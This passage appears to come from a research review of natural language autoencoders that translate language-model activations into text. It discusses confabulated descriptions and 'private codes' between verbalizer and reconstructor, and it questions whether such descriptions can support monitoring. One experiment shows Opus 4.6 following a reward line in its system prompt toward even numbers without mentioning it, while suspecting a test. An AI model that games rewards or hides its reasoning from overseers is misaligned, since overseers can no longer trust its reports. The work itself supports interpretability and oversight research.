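$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0 + 4 + 2 + 2) = 2.$$

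Now a description says that the activation is horizontal. This is true, and it halves the number of possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses "right" again, the average error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 4) = 2.$$

No other guess of length 1 does better. In general, if $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the activations that fit description $z$, the lowest possible average error is $2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$. Here the mean is zero with or without the description, so the description "horizontal" doesn't improve the verbalizer's score. The description "right" would improve it, because it moves the mean to $(1,0)$ and the error to zero.

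In this deliberately extreme example, the remaining possibilities cancel out exactly. With real activations, most informative descriptions will shift the mean at least a little. Lek and colleagues do not measure how much information is lost through such cancellation.

### Rebuilding from a noisy copy

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a second clue. Besides the description, it receives a copy of the activation blurred with random noise $\epsilon$:

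$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1.$$

The reconstructor's task is to remove the noise. The description now helps whenever it excludes a possibility that the noisy copy leaves open.

In the example, Lek and colleagues set the noise to 0.6 times the strength of the signal and take a noisy copy that, after rescaling, lies at $(0.55, 0.5)$. This point is nearly as close to "up" as to "right". Without the description, the probabilities are about 51% for "right", 44% for "up" and 5% for the other two together, so the best estimate falls between "right" and "up", at about $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" in the description rules out "up", which raises the probability of "right" to about 96%, moves the estimate to $(0.91, 0)$ and reduces the error to about 0.01.

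How much a description helps depends on the noise. An almost clean copy gives the activation away whatever the description says, and a copy that is all noise leaves the reconstructor with only the mean, as before. The reward therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. If $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and $\lambda = \log(a_t^2/b_t^2)$ measures how clean the copy is, then

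$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}\|^2 \, d\lambda.$$

Apart from a term that is the same for every description of $h$, this is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor's model assigns to $h$ given the description. In the four-direction example, knowing the axis adds about $\log 2$ on average, the information gained by halving the possibilities.

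The next table compares Flow-NLA with reruns of the original method. "Behaviour" is the score for predicting whether the source model answers, refuses or asks for clarification.

| Source model | Training | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour | Unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
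| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions are about as useful as the original method's, apart from somewhat lower behaviour scores for Qwen and Apertus, and the share of unsupported assertions is 8 to 17 percentage points lower. Flow-NLA scores almost as well as the original method on the questions about paired texts, so it can't have dropped much of the detail that tells similar texts apart. This matters because vaguer descriptions could also lower the share of unsupported assertions, since claims about themes are true more often. Most of Flow-NLA's assertions are still unsupported.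 The improvement comes from avoiding the rise in unsupported assertions during training, and the rate stays near or below its level after the warm start.

It's less clear why the new reward has this effect. The four-direction argument shows that Flow-NLA can reward information that the old objective ignores, but not that the information has to come in true sentences. Suppose a verbalizer can tell from an activation only that the direction is horizontal, and writes "right" or "left" at random. A reconstructor trained alongside it will learn that both words mean "horizontal", and either reward will score the invented direction the same as "horizontal". Lek and colleagues accept that their reward may still favour unsupported wording and call its effect on confabulation an empirical question. They also caution against attributing the whole difference to the objective, because they changed more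 than the reward. For example, Flow-NLA scores descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the current one, which makes the reward steadier.

### Changing one claim at a time

In the deletion test, removing "the text mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" takes out both a particular source and a hint about the theme, so a larger error afterwards could come from losing either. To fix this, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaces each specific claim with a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description unchanged. If the reconstruction gets clearly worse, the claim is *grounded*, which means only that the reconstructor depends on it. A grounded claim may still be false, and the source model may not use the information in it.

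The audit covered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, which also scored worst for unsupported assertions. The NLA reconstructed activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the similarity to an unrelated activation and 1 is a perfect match, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded. That share ranged from 1.6% with the strictest threshold to 4.2% with the most lenient.

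Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the reconstruction score responds weakly even to information known to be in the activation. In a control, the test detected a topic known to be present only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be nearer 7% or 8%. That would still be small, but the test may miss details at a different rate than it misses topics.

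The reconstruction survived paraphrasing, as in Anthropic's tests, but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the words matter mainly for the gist they convey together. Probes also recovered the gist from the activations better than they recovered specific facts (about 18% against 6%, after correcting for chance). For this NLA, then, most of the details are false because the activation doesn't contain them in a form that the verbalizer or the probes can extract, and the reward is nearly the same whichever details the verbalizer makes up.

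A different failure appeared in small synthetic experiments where Dingeto knew every fact. The source model read stories or marketplace scenes built from a template with slots. In all five runs with standard training, the NLA developed "private codes", the study's term for claims that were false but grounded. One code occupied a slot whose value came later in the text than the point where the activation was taken, so the source model could not have known it. The verbalizer made a claim about the value anyway, and the reconstructor had learned to use that claim as a signal for something else.

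To check that the code was private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Paraphrasing leaves the false content in place, so an independent reconstructor is a better test. It is unclear how common such codes are in full-sized NLAs, where the descriptions are much freer than a filled-in template.

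Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims taught it to merge and repackage its sentences, which improved its reward but left the results of the claim-by-claim audit unchanged. Dingeto therefore changed how the source model is trained. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one of its layers and adds their errors to the ordinary language-modelling loss, so that chosen facts stay easy to read from the model's activations.

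In the synthetic setting, new NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, and 64 chosen words, the gain was partial. The verbalizer's statements about which words had occurred were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a control model. A newly trained probe did better on the same activations. When it found as many of the words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of its positive answers were correct.

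That makes the probe a useful check on the description. Given one true and one false claim by the verbalizer, it ranked the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the control model. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a description with an absent one, choosing the replacement that gives the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the reconstruction penalty for the false word. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time on the RECAP model, but only 51% of the time, about chance, on the control. The protection covered only words in the chosen set, and a developer has to build it in during training.

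RECAP also distinguishes unusually clearly between what can be read from an activation and what the model uses. The chosen words became easy to read from Pythia's activations, and the verbalizer's descriptions became more accurate. But when Dingeto swapped the activations at that layer, the model's behaviour barely changed.

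## False descriptions that still identify the activation

An NLA's reward depends on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, so in principle a description could get a high reward without containing any true claims. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) tested how close a real NLA can come to this in the experiments mentioned earlier, which used deliberately bad starting points. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and varied the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start.

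### What training removes

In one experiment, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's descriptions. They chose this line, from the Roman senator Cato the Elder, because Qwen almost certainly has no such opinion. If the finished NLA had repeated it, a reader might have attributed to Qwen a view that came from Claude's descriptions. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps.

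They then made the addition harder to remove by having Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One description compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of the NLA's descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for it.

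Training replaces a false sentence that appears in every description with words that vary with the activation, probably because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens and a constant sentence carries no information for reconstructing the activation. This makes NLAs robust to some kinds of bad data, but training should remove a constant true sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of France", just as fast.

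### Starting from falsehoods

For the main experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the features of a text that matter most for predicting what comes next, and then to write something related to those features but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude didn't manage to make everything false, and in particular it almost always quoted the last word or fragment of the text correctly.

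The table compares the resulting NLA with one that had a normal warm start.

| Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's own descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true, finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

For the last two rows, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 against the text. The percentages are average scores, so they include partial credit. The judge was instructed to be lenient and to skip claims whose truth it couldn't determine, so harsh judging doesn't explain the low rates.

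If reconstruction strongly rewarded truth, the share of true claims should have risen in both NLAs. It rose slightly in the NLA with the false start and fell by almost two thirds in the normal one, even as reconstruction improved. One finished NLA's claims are true about 11 times as often as the other's, but their FVEs differ by only 0.02. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE (0.61) than either, yet its claims are true far more often (64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details). FVE is not strictly comparable between source models, but it is clearly a poor guide to which NLA's claims are more often true.

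Zhang and Turner used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, and larger models may behave differently. But their experiment shows that descriptions can have a high FVE with almost no true claims, so FVE alone can't be used as evidence that a description is true.

### How false text carries information

One of the two explanations Zhang and Turner suggest for the high score is that the few true parts of a description, especially the last token, are enough to produce it. In their example, a text about exercise machines breaks off at "exer". The NLA with the false start described a text on "exercise book design" for rehabilitation and invented two quotations, but correctly gave "exer" as the final fragment. The normal NLA also invented a quotation and got the fragment right. The judge probably gives little credit for a correct fragment inside a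 false claim, which would explain how the descriptions can quote the ending correctly and still score 0.7%.

An NLA description typically has three paragraphs, and there is good evidence that the last one, which is about the final token, matters for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing both of the others barely affected it. They also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps. But the last paragraph also contains invented quotations and guesses about the next words, so these results don't show how much the token itself contributes. A cleaner test would keep the token and replace everything else in the description with claims about an unrelated text.

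The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns the pattern. Claude was told to write falsehoods related to the real features, so "exercise book design" still points towards exercise. The pattern could also be one that no reader would notice. Zhang and Turner compare this to *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on number sequences from another model picks up that model's preference for a particular animal, although the sequences contain no references to animals.

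The evidence for such a hidden pattern is weaker. The verbalizer learned to imitate the false descriptions almost as well as the normal ones (a loss of 1.43 against 1.39), which would be odd if the false details had no regular connection to the activation. But most words in a description follow from its format and grammar, so the loss reveals little about the details. In Dingeto's synthetic experiments, a verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes of this kind, but nobody has shown that this NLA did.

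A quick follow-up experiment suggests why the details are false. Its warm start replaced Claude's descriptions with the last 64 tokens of each text. Given those tokens, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81, better than any of the finished NLAs above. But the verbalizer couldn't reproduce the tokens from the activation, and the FVE of the full round trip was 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67, about the same as with a normal start. By then the verbalizer was writing imitations of the text. For a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote archaic-sounding advice about friendship. For a page of paleo recipes, it invented a cookbook blurb that correctly ended on the fragment "macaron".

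The verbalizer may be unable to produce the true text, even when that text would be the best possible message. It can instead write an approximation with the right last token and often the right topic or style.

### A line-up of rival accounts

These experiments compare whole NLAs, but someone who relies on a description needs to know whether a particular claim in it is true. Kevin Denamganaï tests this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft that cites Zhang and Turner's results as support. He points out that a description succeeds in training if it leads the reconstructor to one activation, and that nothing requires it to rule out a rival description. Someone overseeing a model, however, has to choose between contrary accounts of the same activation, for example whether the user is asking about trademark or copyright.

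Testing people on hundreds of such choices would be slow, so Denamganaï uses the reconstructor as a surrogate monitor. It turns each candidate account $c$ into a vector, and the account's score is the similarity between that vector and the real activation $h$:

$$\text{score}(c, h) = \cos\big(\hat{h}(c),\, h\big).$$

The test treats the NLA's own description as the true one. It compares that description's score with those of up to eight alternatives, calculates the percentage it beats, and averages this over conversations. Guessing would give 50%. The activations come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were taken near the end of 40 real conversations with chatbots.

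| Rivals in the line-up | Rivals that the NLA's own account outscored |
|---|---|
| Accounts of activations from other conversations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same account with one claim changed | 60.2% |
| The same account with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9% |

The figure for one changed claim comes from 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance. Changing two or four claims gave similar results. Six kinds of mechanical swap, which replace a word without necessarily making a claim false, all gave results at chance. Together, these results are weak evidence that the score responds to a change in meaning.

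One rival description changed only "trademark" to "copyright" and left the other eight claims as they were. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also wrote these edits. A language model judge found that only 48% of the edits meant to change one claim had changed the meaning, partly because some only swapped synonyms such as "benefits" and "advantages". The 60.2% includes only edits that the judge confirmed had changed the meaning.

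An edited description still identifies its activation about as well as the original. When the surrogate had to match a description to one of 40 activations, it was right 94.9% of the time with edited descriptions and 95.0% with originals. This is because changing one claim adds little to the reconstruction error. The reconstruction from an NLA's own description is about 22 degrees from the activation. Changing one claim increased this angle by an average of 0.06 degrees, while substituting a description of another activation increased it by almost 24 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as changing a claim. A false description in familiar words can therefore score better than an accurate paraphrase.

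### The rewrite control

The surrogate might also have scored the edited accounts poorly because an outside model had written part of them. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed their own way of using words, unfamiliar wording could lower the score regardless of meaning. To test this, Denamganaï had the outside model rewrite descriptions from 60 conversations without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the angle to another activation's account. Shuffling the words of the original moved it by 15.2%, so the reconstructor depends more on word order than on exact wording. The edited accounts in the line-up keep the original order and 96% to 98% of the original tokens.

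Unfamiliar wording is therefore unlikely to have caused the poor result. But the control has weaknesses. The rewriting model and the NLA both derive from Qwen2.5-7B, so they may share tendencies that a less closely related model would not have. Also, 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the angle to another account, even though a judge considered their meaning unchanged.

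### Whether the "true" account is true

The line-up assumes that every claim in the NLA's own description is true, which is unlikely. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support 92.6% of the assertions in descriptions from Anthropic's NLA for this same source model. If a conversation is about patents and the description has "trademark", changing the word to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and the surrogate has no right answer to find.

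A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $q$ of the original claims are true, and that the score always favours a true claim over a false one but has no preference between two false ones. The NLA's own account would then win with probability

$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+q).$$

This gives 60.2% when $q$ is about 0.20, so a perfect detector of false claims would produce the observed result if only a fifth of the original claims were true. If nearly all of them were true, the same result would mean the detector was very weak. Lek and colleagues' rate would imply a $q$ of about 0.07, but they used other texts and counted every assertion. The edited claims may also concern the topic more often, which NLAs tend to get right.

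The score is still unlikely to be a perfect detector of truth. Training can bias the reconstructor towards the verbalizer's usual wording even when it is false, which could also push the line-up result above 50%. Dingeto's finding that few specific claims in this NLA's descriptions affect the reconstruction also suggests that the score is insensitive to single claims, and that finding doesn't depend on the original descriptions being true. The line-up result of 60.2% is consistent with this insensitivity, but it can't be read as the rate at which the score identifies true descriptions.

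Denamganaï acknowledges the assumption and connects it to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when nothing outside the model can confirm it. But his line-ups only concern claims about a conversation, which anyone can check against the transcript. He checks that the new content in a rival is absent from the conversation. Checking the original claim in a similar way, and keeping only pairs in which it is true, would remove most of the difficulty.

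The surrogate also differs from a human overseer, who wouldn't need to reconstruct anything. If the description says "trademark", a person who trusts it will choose the trademark account every time and be right whenever the description is right. The person's accuracy depends on whether the NLA's claims are true, but the line-up measures whether the reconstruction score favours those claims over rival ones. This difference weakens Denamganaï's argument that the surrogate's results are an upper bound on what a person could get from the NLA. Denamganaï bases that argument on two advantages of the surrogate: its reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, and it compares accounts with the real activation.

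None of this affects the 320 correct comparisons with descriptions of other activations. Those comparisons show only that each description fits its own activation better than a description from another conversation does, and a rough summary of the topic would be enough for that.

### A code book of false sentences

Descriptions can identify activations perfectly even when every description is false. Suppose, for example, that an NLA has only four activations to describe, and its verbalizer and reconstructor have learned this code.

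| Text the activation comes from | What the verbalizer writes | Activation the reconstructor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | "This is a court judgment" | Bread recipe |
| Court judgment | "This is a football report" | Court judgment |
| Football report | "This is a weather forecast" | Football report |
| Weather forecast | "This is a bread recipe" | Weather forecast |

The FVE is 1, although every sentence is false. With four equally likely activations, each sentence carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information, as much as a true label would. If the verbalizer instead wrote the true sentence "This is a bread recipe" for the recipe, the reconstructor would return the activation for the weather forecast, and the reward would fall.

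Paraphrasing would not expose this code, but a test with an independent reconstructor would, as with the private codes in Dingeto's experiments. The line-up test would miss it because the scoring assumes that the NLA's description is true. "This is a court judgment" would outscore the true account of the recipe, and the test would count this as a success.

Real NLAs are much less arbitrary than this. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the verbalizer's words fairly close to their ordinary sense. There is also evidence that different reconstructors can use the same descriptions. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor used descriptions from another model's verbalizer. This worsened reconstruction by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. A private code book would have failed completely, so the descriptions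 must carry much of their information in a form that both models can use, such as the topic of the text. The NLA with the false start lies somewhere between the code book and an accurate summary.

### Identifying a state and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem is more basic than false details about the input. A successful reconstruction shows that a description is *sufficient* to recover an activation, but they call an explanation faithful only if it correctly states the role an internal state plays in producing the output. This is stricter than requiring the source model to use the information in the description, since a description could name information the model uses and still misstate how the model uses it.

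They divide descriptions into clauses that identify a state and clauses that characterise it. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score.

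The characterising clause usually affects the reconstruction, because the reconstructor takes the whole description as input. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the clause's score depends on where it moves the reconstructed vector, so a false clause that moves it to the same place scores the same. If the social-class clause happened to bring the vector closer to the activation than the true explanation did, it would score better.

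Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in the same way. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most, and deleting unrelated false ones worsened it least. Šekrst and Geld argue that this order would be expected if the reconstructor responded to closeness in meaning rather than to truth, because true claims about a text are usually the closest to it.

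The argument is convincing about what the score can prove, but it does not show that characterising clauses are usually false. True accounts of a model's processing might tend to lie closest to the right activation, and training would then favour them on average. The evidence from claims about the text is discouraging. Truth and closeness should be easier to connect there, yet the normal Qwen NLA lost most of its true claims during training. But nobody has measured the corresponding rate for claims about processing, which could be higher or lower.

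### What would answer the argument

A better reconstruction score would not guarantee true descriptions, because the code book already has a perfect score. Checking the transcript can show whether a claim about the input is true, and training could include such checks. Denamganaï proposes adding a term to the objective that rewards true descriptions over close alternatives. Some of the necessary information may already be in the reconstructor's output. A small classifier trained on that output distinguished the NLA's descriptions from altered versions 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the ordinary similarity score. However, the alterations changed the wording rather than the facts, and he has not tested the classifier on descriptions that contain a false claim.

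For claims about what an internal state does, Šekrst and Geld require an *independent* check, one that could prove the description wrong and that the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to. Their example is an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had not been using "Texas" to find the capital, the answer should not have changed to Sacramento.

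They also want NLAs to put identifying clauses and characterising clauses in separate fields, and to mark untested characterisations as hypotheses. This would help readers see which part the score supports, but some clauses will do both. For example, "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" identifies a state by saying what it does.

Descriptions should be checked more thoroughly when acting on a wrong one would do more harm. Šekrst and Geld would accept untested descriptions as leads in exploratory work if the NLA's error rate is known, but in an audit they would record a description only after it has passed an intervention test. They suggest using the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about processing. This is a cautious working assumption, but claims about processing could be wrong less often.

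The proposed procedure first edits the characterising clause, then runs the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score is no evidence for the clause. If they differ, a researcher can add the difference to the source model's activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the edited clause predicts.

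## Editing a description to change the model's behaviour

Šekrst and Geld propose a check that ends with an experiment on the source model, because finding information in an activation can't show that the model uses it. Researchers working with probes learned this before anyone trained a verbalizer.

### Properties a model encodes without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the task, both main verbs were always in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. They then trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had trained only on past-tense pairs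 and 82.9% accurate when it had trained on an equally large sample with both tenses.

Much of the tense information came from the networks' word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, and varying tense in the training data again made almost no difference.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. A random half of the strings contained an irrelevant "c". A probe could detect the "c" from the network's vectors well above chance, though less well when the vectors were small. Large vectors may be able to hold information that the task doesn't require, and the activations that verbalizers read have thousands of dimensions.

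### Removing a property

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses some information is to take it away. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from BERT's activation $h$. If $W$ holds the classifier's weights, there is a projection $P$ for which

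$$W P h = 0,$$

so the classifier can't extract anything from $Ph$. Another classifier might still find the property along other directions. They therefore trained a new one on the projected activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then had to predict words from what was left.

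Deleting many directions from an activation damages it regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT was 94% accurate with nothing deleted, because the input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
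|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, 26 points better than always guessing the more common answer, but BERT predicts words slightly better without this information. For types of name, the probe is only 7 points better than always guessing the most common answer, yet removing the information lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 9 points more than removing random directions does. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what information the model needs.

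BERT's errors also matched the missing property. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in the sentences they inspected.

They count grammatical relations among the properties that matter for predicting words, but their evidence for this is weak. Their procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

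Removal can also miss information that the model uses, because it only removes what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild what was removed. It can also take away related information that lies along the same directions. Each result applies only to the layer tested. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm, but removing them from the middle layers made predictions of hidden words somewhat worse.

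### From an edited sentence to a vector

With an NLA, researchers can intervene without training a classifier for each property, because the reconstructor turns any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6. They edited a description $z$ of an activation $h$ to get $z'$, and took the difference between the two reconstructions, $\Delta = \hat{h}(z') - \hat{h}(z)$. They then ran the source model on the same prompt, added the difference at the token and layer that $h$ came from, and let the model continue. Before adding the difference, they rescaled it:

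$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

Inserting $\hat{h}(z')$ itself would lose whatever the reconstructor misses, which is a good deal of the original activation. Using the difference keeps the rest of $h$ in place and cancels errors that both reconstructions share. However, rescaling discards the length of $\Delta$, so the researcher has to choose the strength of the edit, and a trivial edit can be applied as strongly as an important one.

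A successful edit also doesn't necessarily show that the verbalizer read anything from the activation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstructor computes its vector while reading a fixed prompt containing the description, not while doing what the source model was doing. $\Delta$ is therefore a difference between reading one text and reading another. Hand-written sentences about a rabbit and a mouse might give much the same direction. If they did, the experiment would show that the source model responds to the direction, but it would not support the original description.

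*VERS* (2026), which uses edited NLA descriptions to steer reasoning models, acknowledges this gap. Its experiments did not include generic texts written by hand, so they don't show that a description of the actual activation was needed. They also suggest that an edit's wording doesn't reliably predict its effect. The main edit replaces a prediction that the model will check its work with a prediction that it will continue the solution. Steering in the opposite direction to this edit added paragraphs of doubt to the model's reasoning, but steering with a direction made by writing doubt into the descriptions did not.

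### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending at the end of the first line. The NLA's description of Opus's activation at that point also mentioned a rabbit several times as the likely ending.

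The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then added the resulting direction only at the line break. In one sample, Opus wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But they put the success rate at only about 50%, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

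This shows that a change at the line break can determine a word Opus writes several tokens later, but not that the change replaced one plan with another. The edited description contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the added vector may just have made Opus more likely to write them anywhere, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The completions fit this explanation quite well, because neither word rhymes with "grab it" and a model still choosing a rhyme should have avoided both. Adding the same vector to a prompt that doesn't call for a poem would help distinguish the two explanations. If "mouse" became just as common there, the effect would have little to do with planning a rhyme.

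In a second intervention, direct patching, the researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited description, rescaled to the original length. This did not change Opus's behaviour, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the plan. The Haiku result is stronger evidence than steering because patching removed the original activation and inserted a vector of the same length.

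Direct patching replaced Opus's original activation with one reconstructed from a description that no longer mentioned a rabbit, yet Opus's behaviour stayed the same. This suggests that its rhyme did not depend on the activation at that layer and token. Opus could still attend to "carrot" and "grab it" in the first line and use what earlier layers had computed at the line break. The test is rough, however, because the edited description still mentioned a "hopping, hungry" animal, and the reconstruction may have kept some trace of the rabbit.

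Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive reconstruction well enough. Results from open models make the first two suggestions plausible. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the same kind of couplet in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the activation at the line break than from the one at the next position. They then took a prompt whose first line ended in "fright", replaced its line-break activations with those from a matching prompt that used "fear" instead, and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear".

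Replacing the activations at the line break in every layer made Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme in 67% of completions, averaged over five such pairs of prompts. None of the other 13 models switched in more than 7%, although replacing the activations at the last word of the line worked in 75% or more for the largest Qwen and Llama models. Those two models encode the rhyme at the line break but get it from the last word itself when they write the next line. A description of their activations at the line break could therefore report the rhyme correctly but describe information that had almost no effect on the poem.

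The location that works also changes between layers of a single model. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation at the last word works well in early layers but stops working around layer 30 of 62, where replacing the activation at the line break begins to work. An NLA reads only one layer, so an edit could fail because the researcher intervened too early or too late in the model.

### From reward to penalty

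The other intervention by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids the problem with "mouse". They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt, which holds a developer's instructions, included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus always chose an odd number without that line, but with it Opus almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward, and they also described the model as suspecting that the prompt was a test and still weighing odd against even.

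The researchers chose the last character of the tag that closes the line of code, where the descriptions mentioned the reward most strongly. In the descriptions, they replaced statements that even numbers earn a reward with statements that even numbers incur a penalty. The verbalizer gives a somewhat different description on each run, so they averaged the directions from five descriptions, added the average at that one character, and sampled an answer. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

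The edit increased odd answers more than a random vector did. Every answer was still a number, so the vector had not just made Opus incoherent. The edit contained no odd number and did not mention the user's request, so promoting words from the description can't explain this result, though it might explain "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief Opus holds before it chooses a number.

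The random vector rules out that any disturbance would have had the same effect, which matters here because Opus's preference for even numbers was fragile. But a random vector is a fairly weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that the model uses. With 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine between them is about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$. A stronger control would use a direction from an unrelated edit to the same description, such as changing the language of the code.

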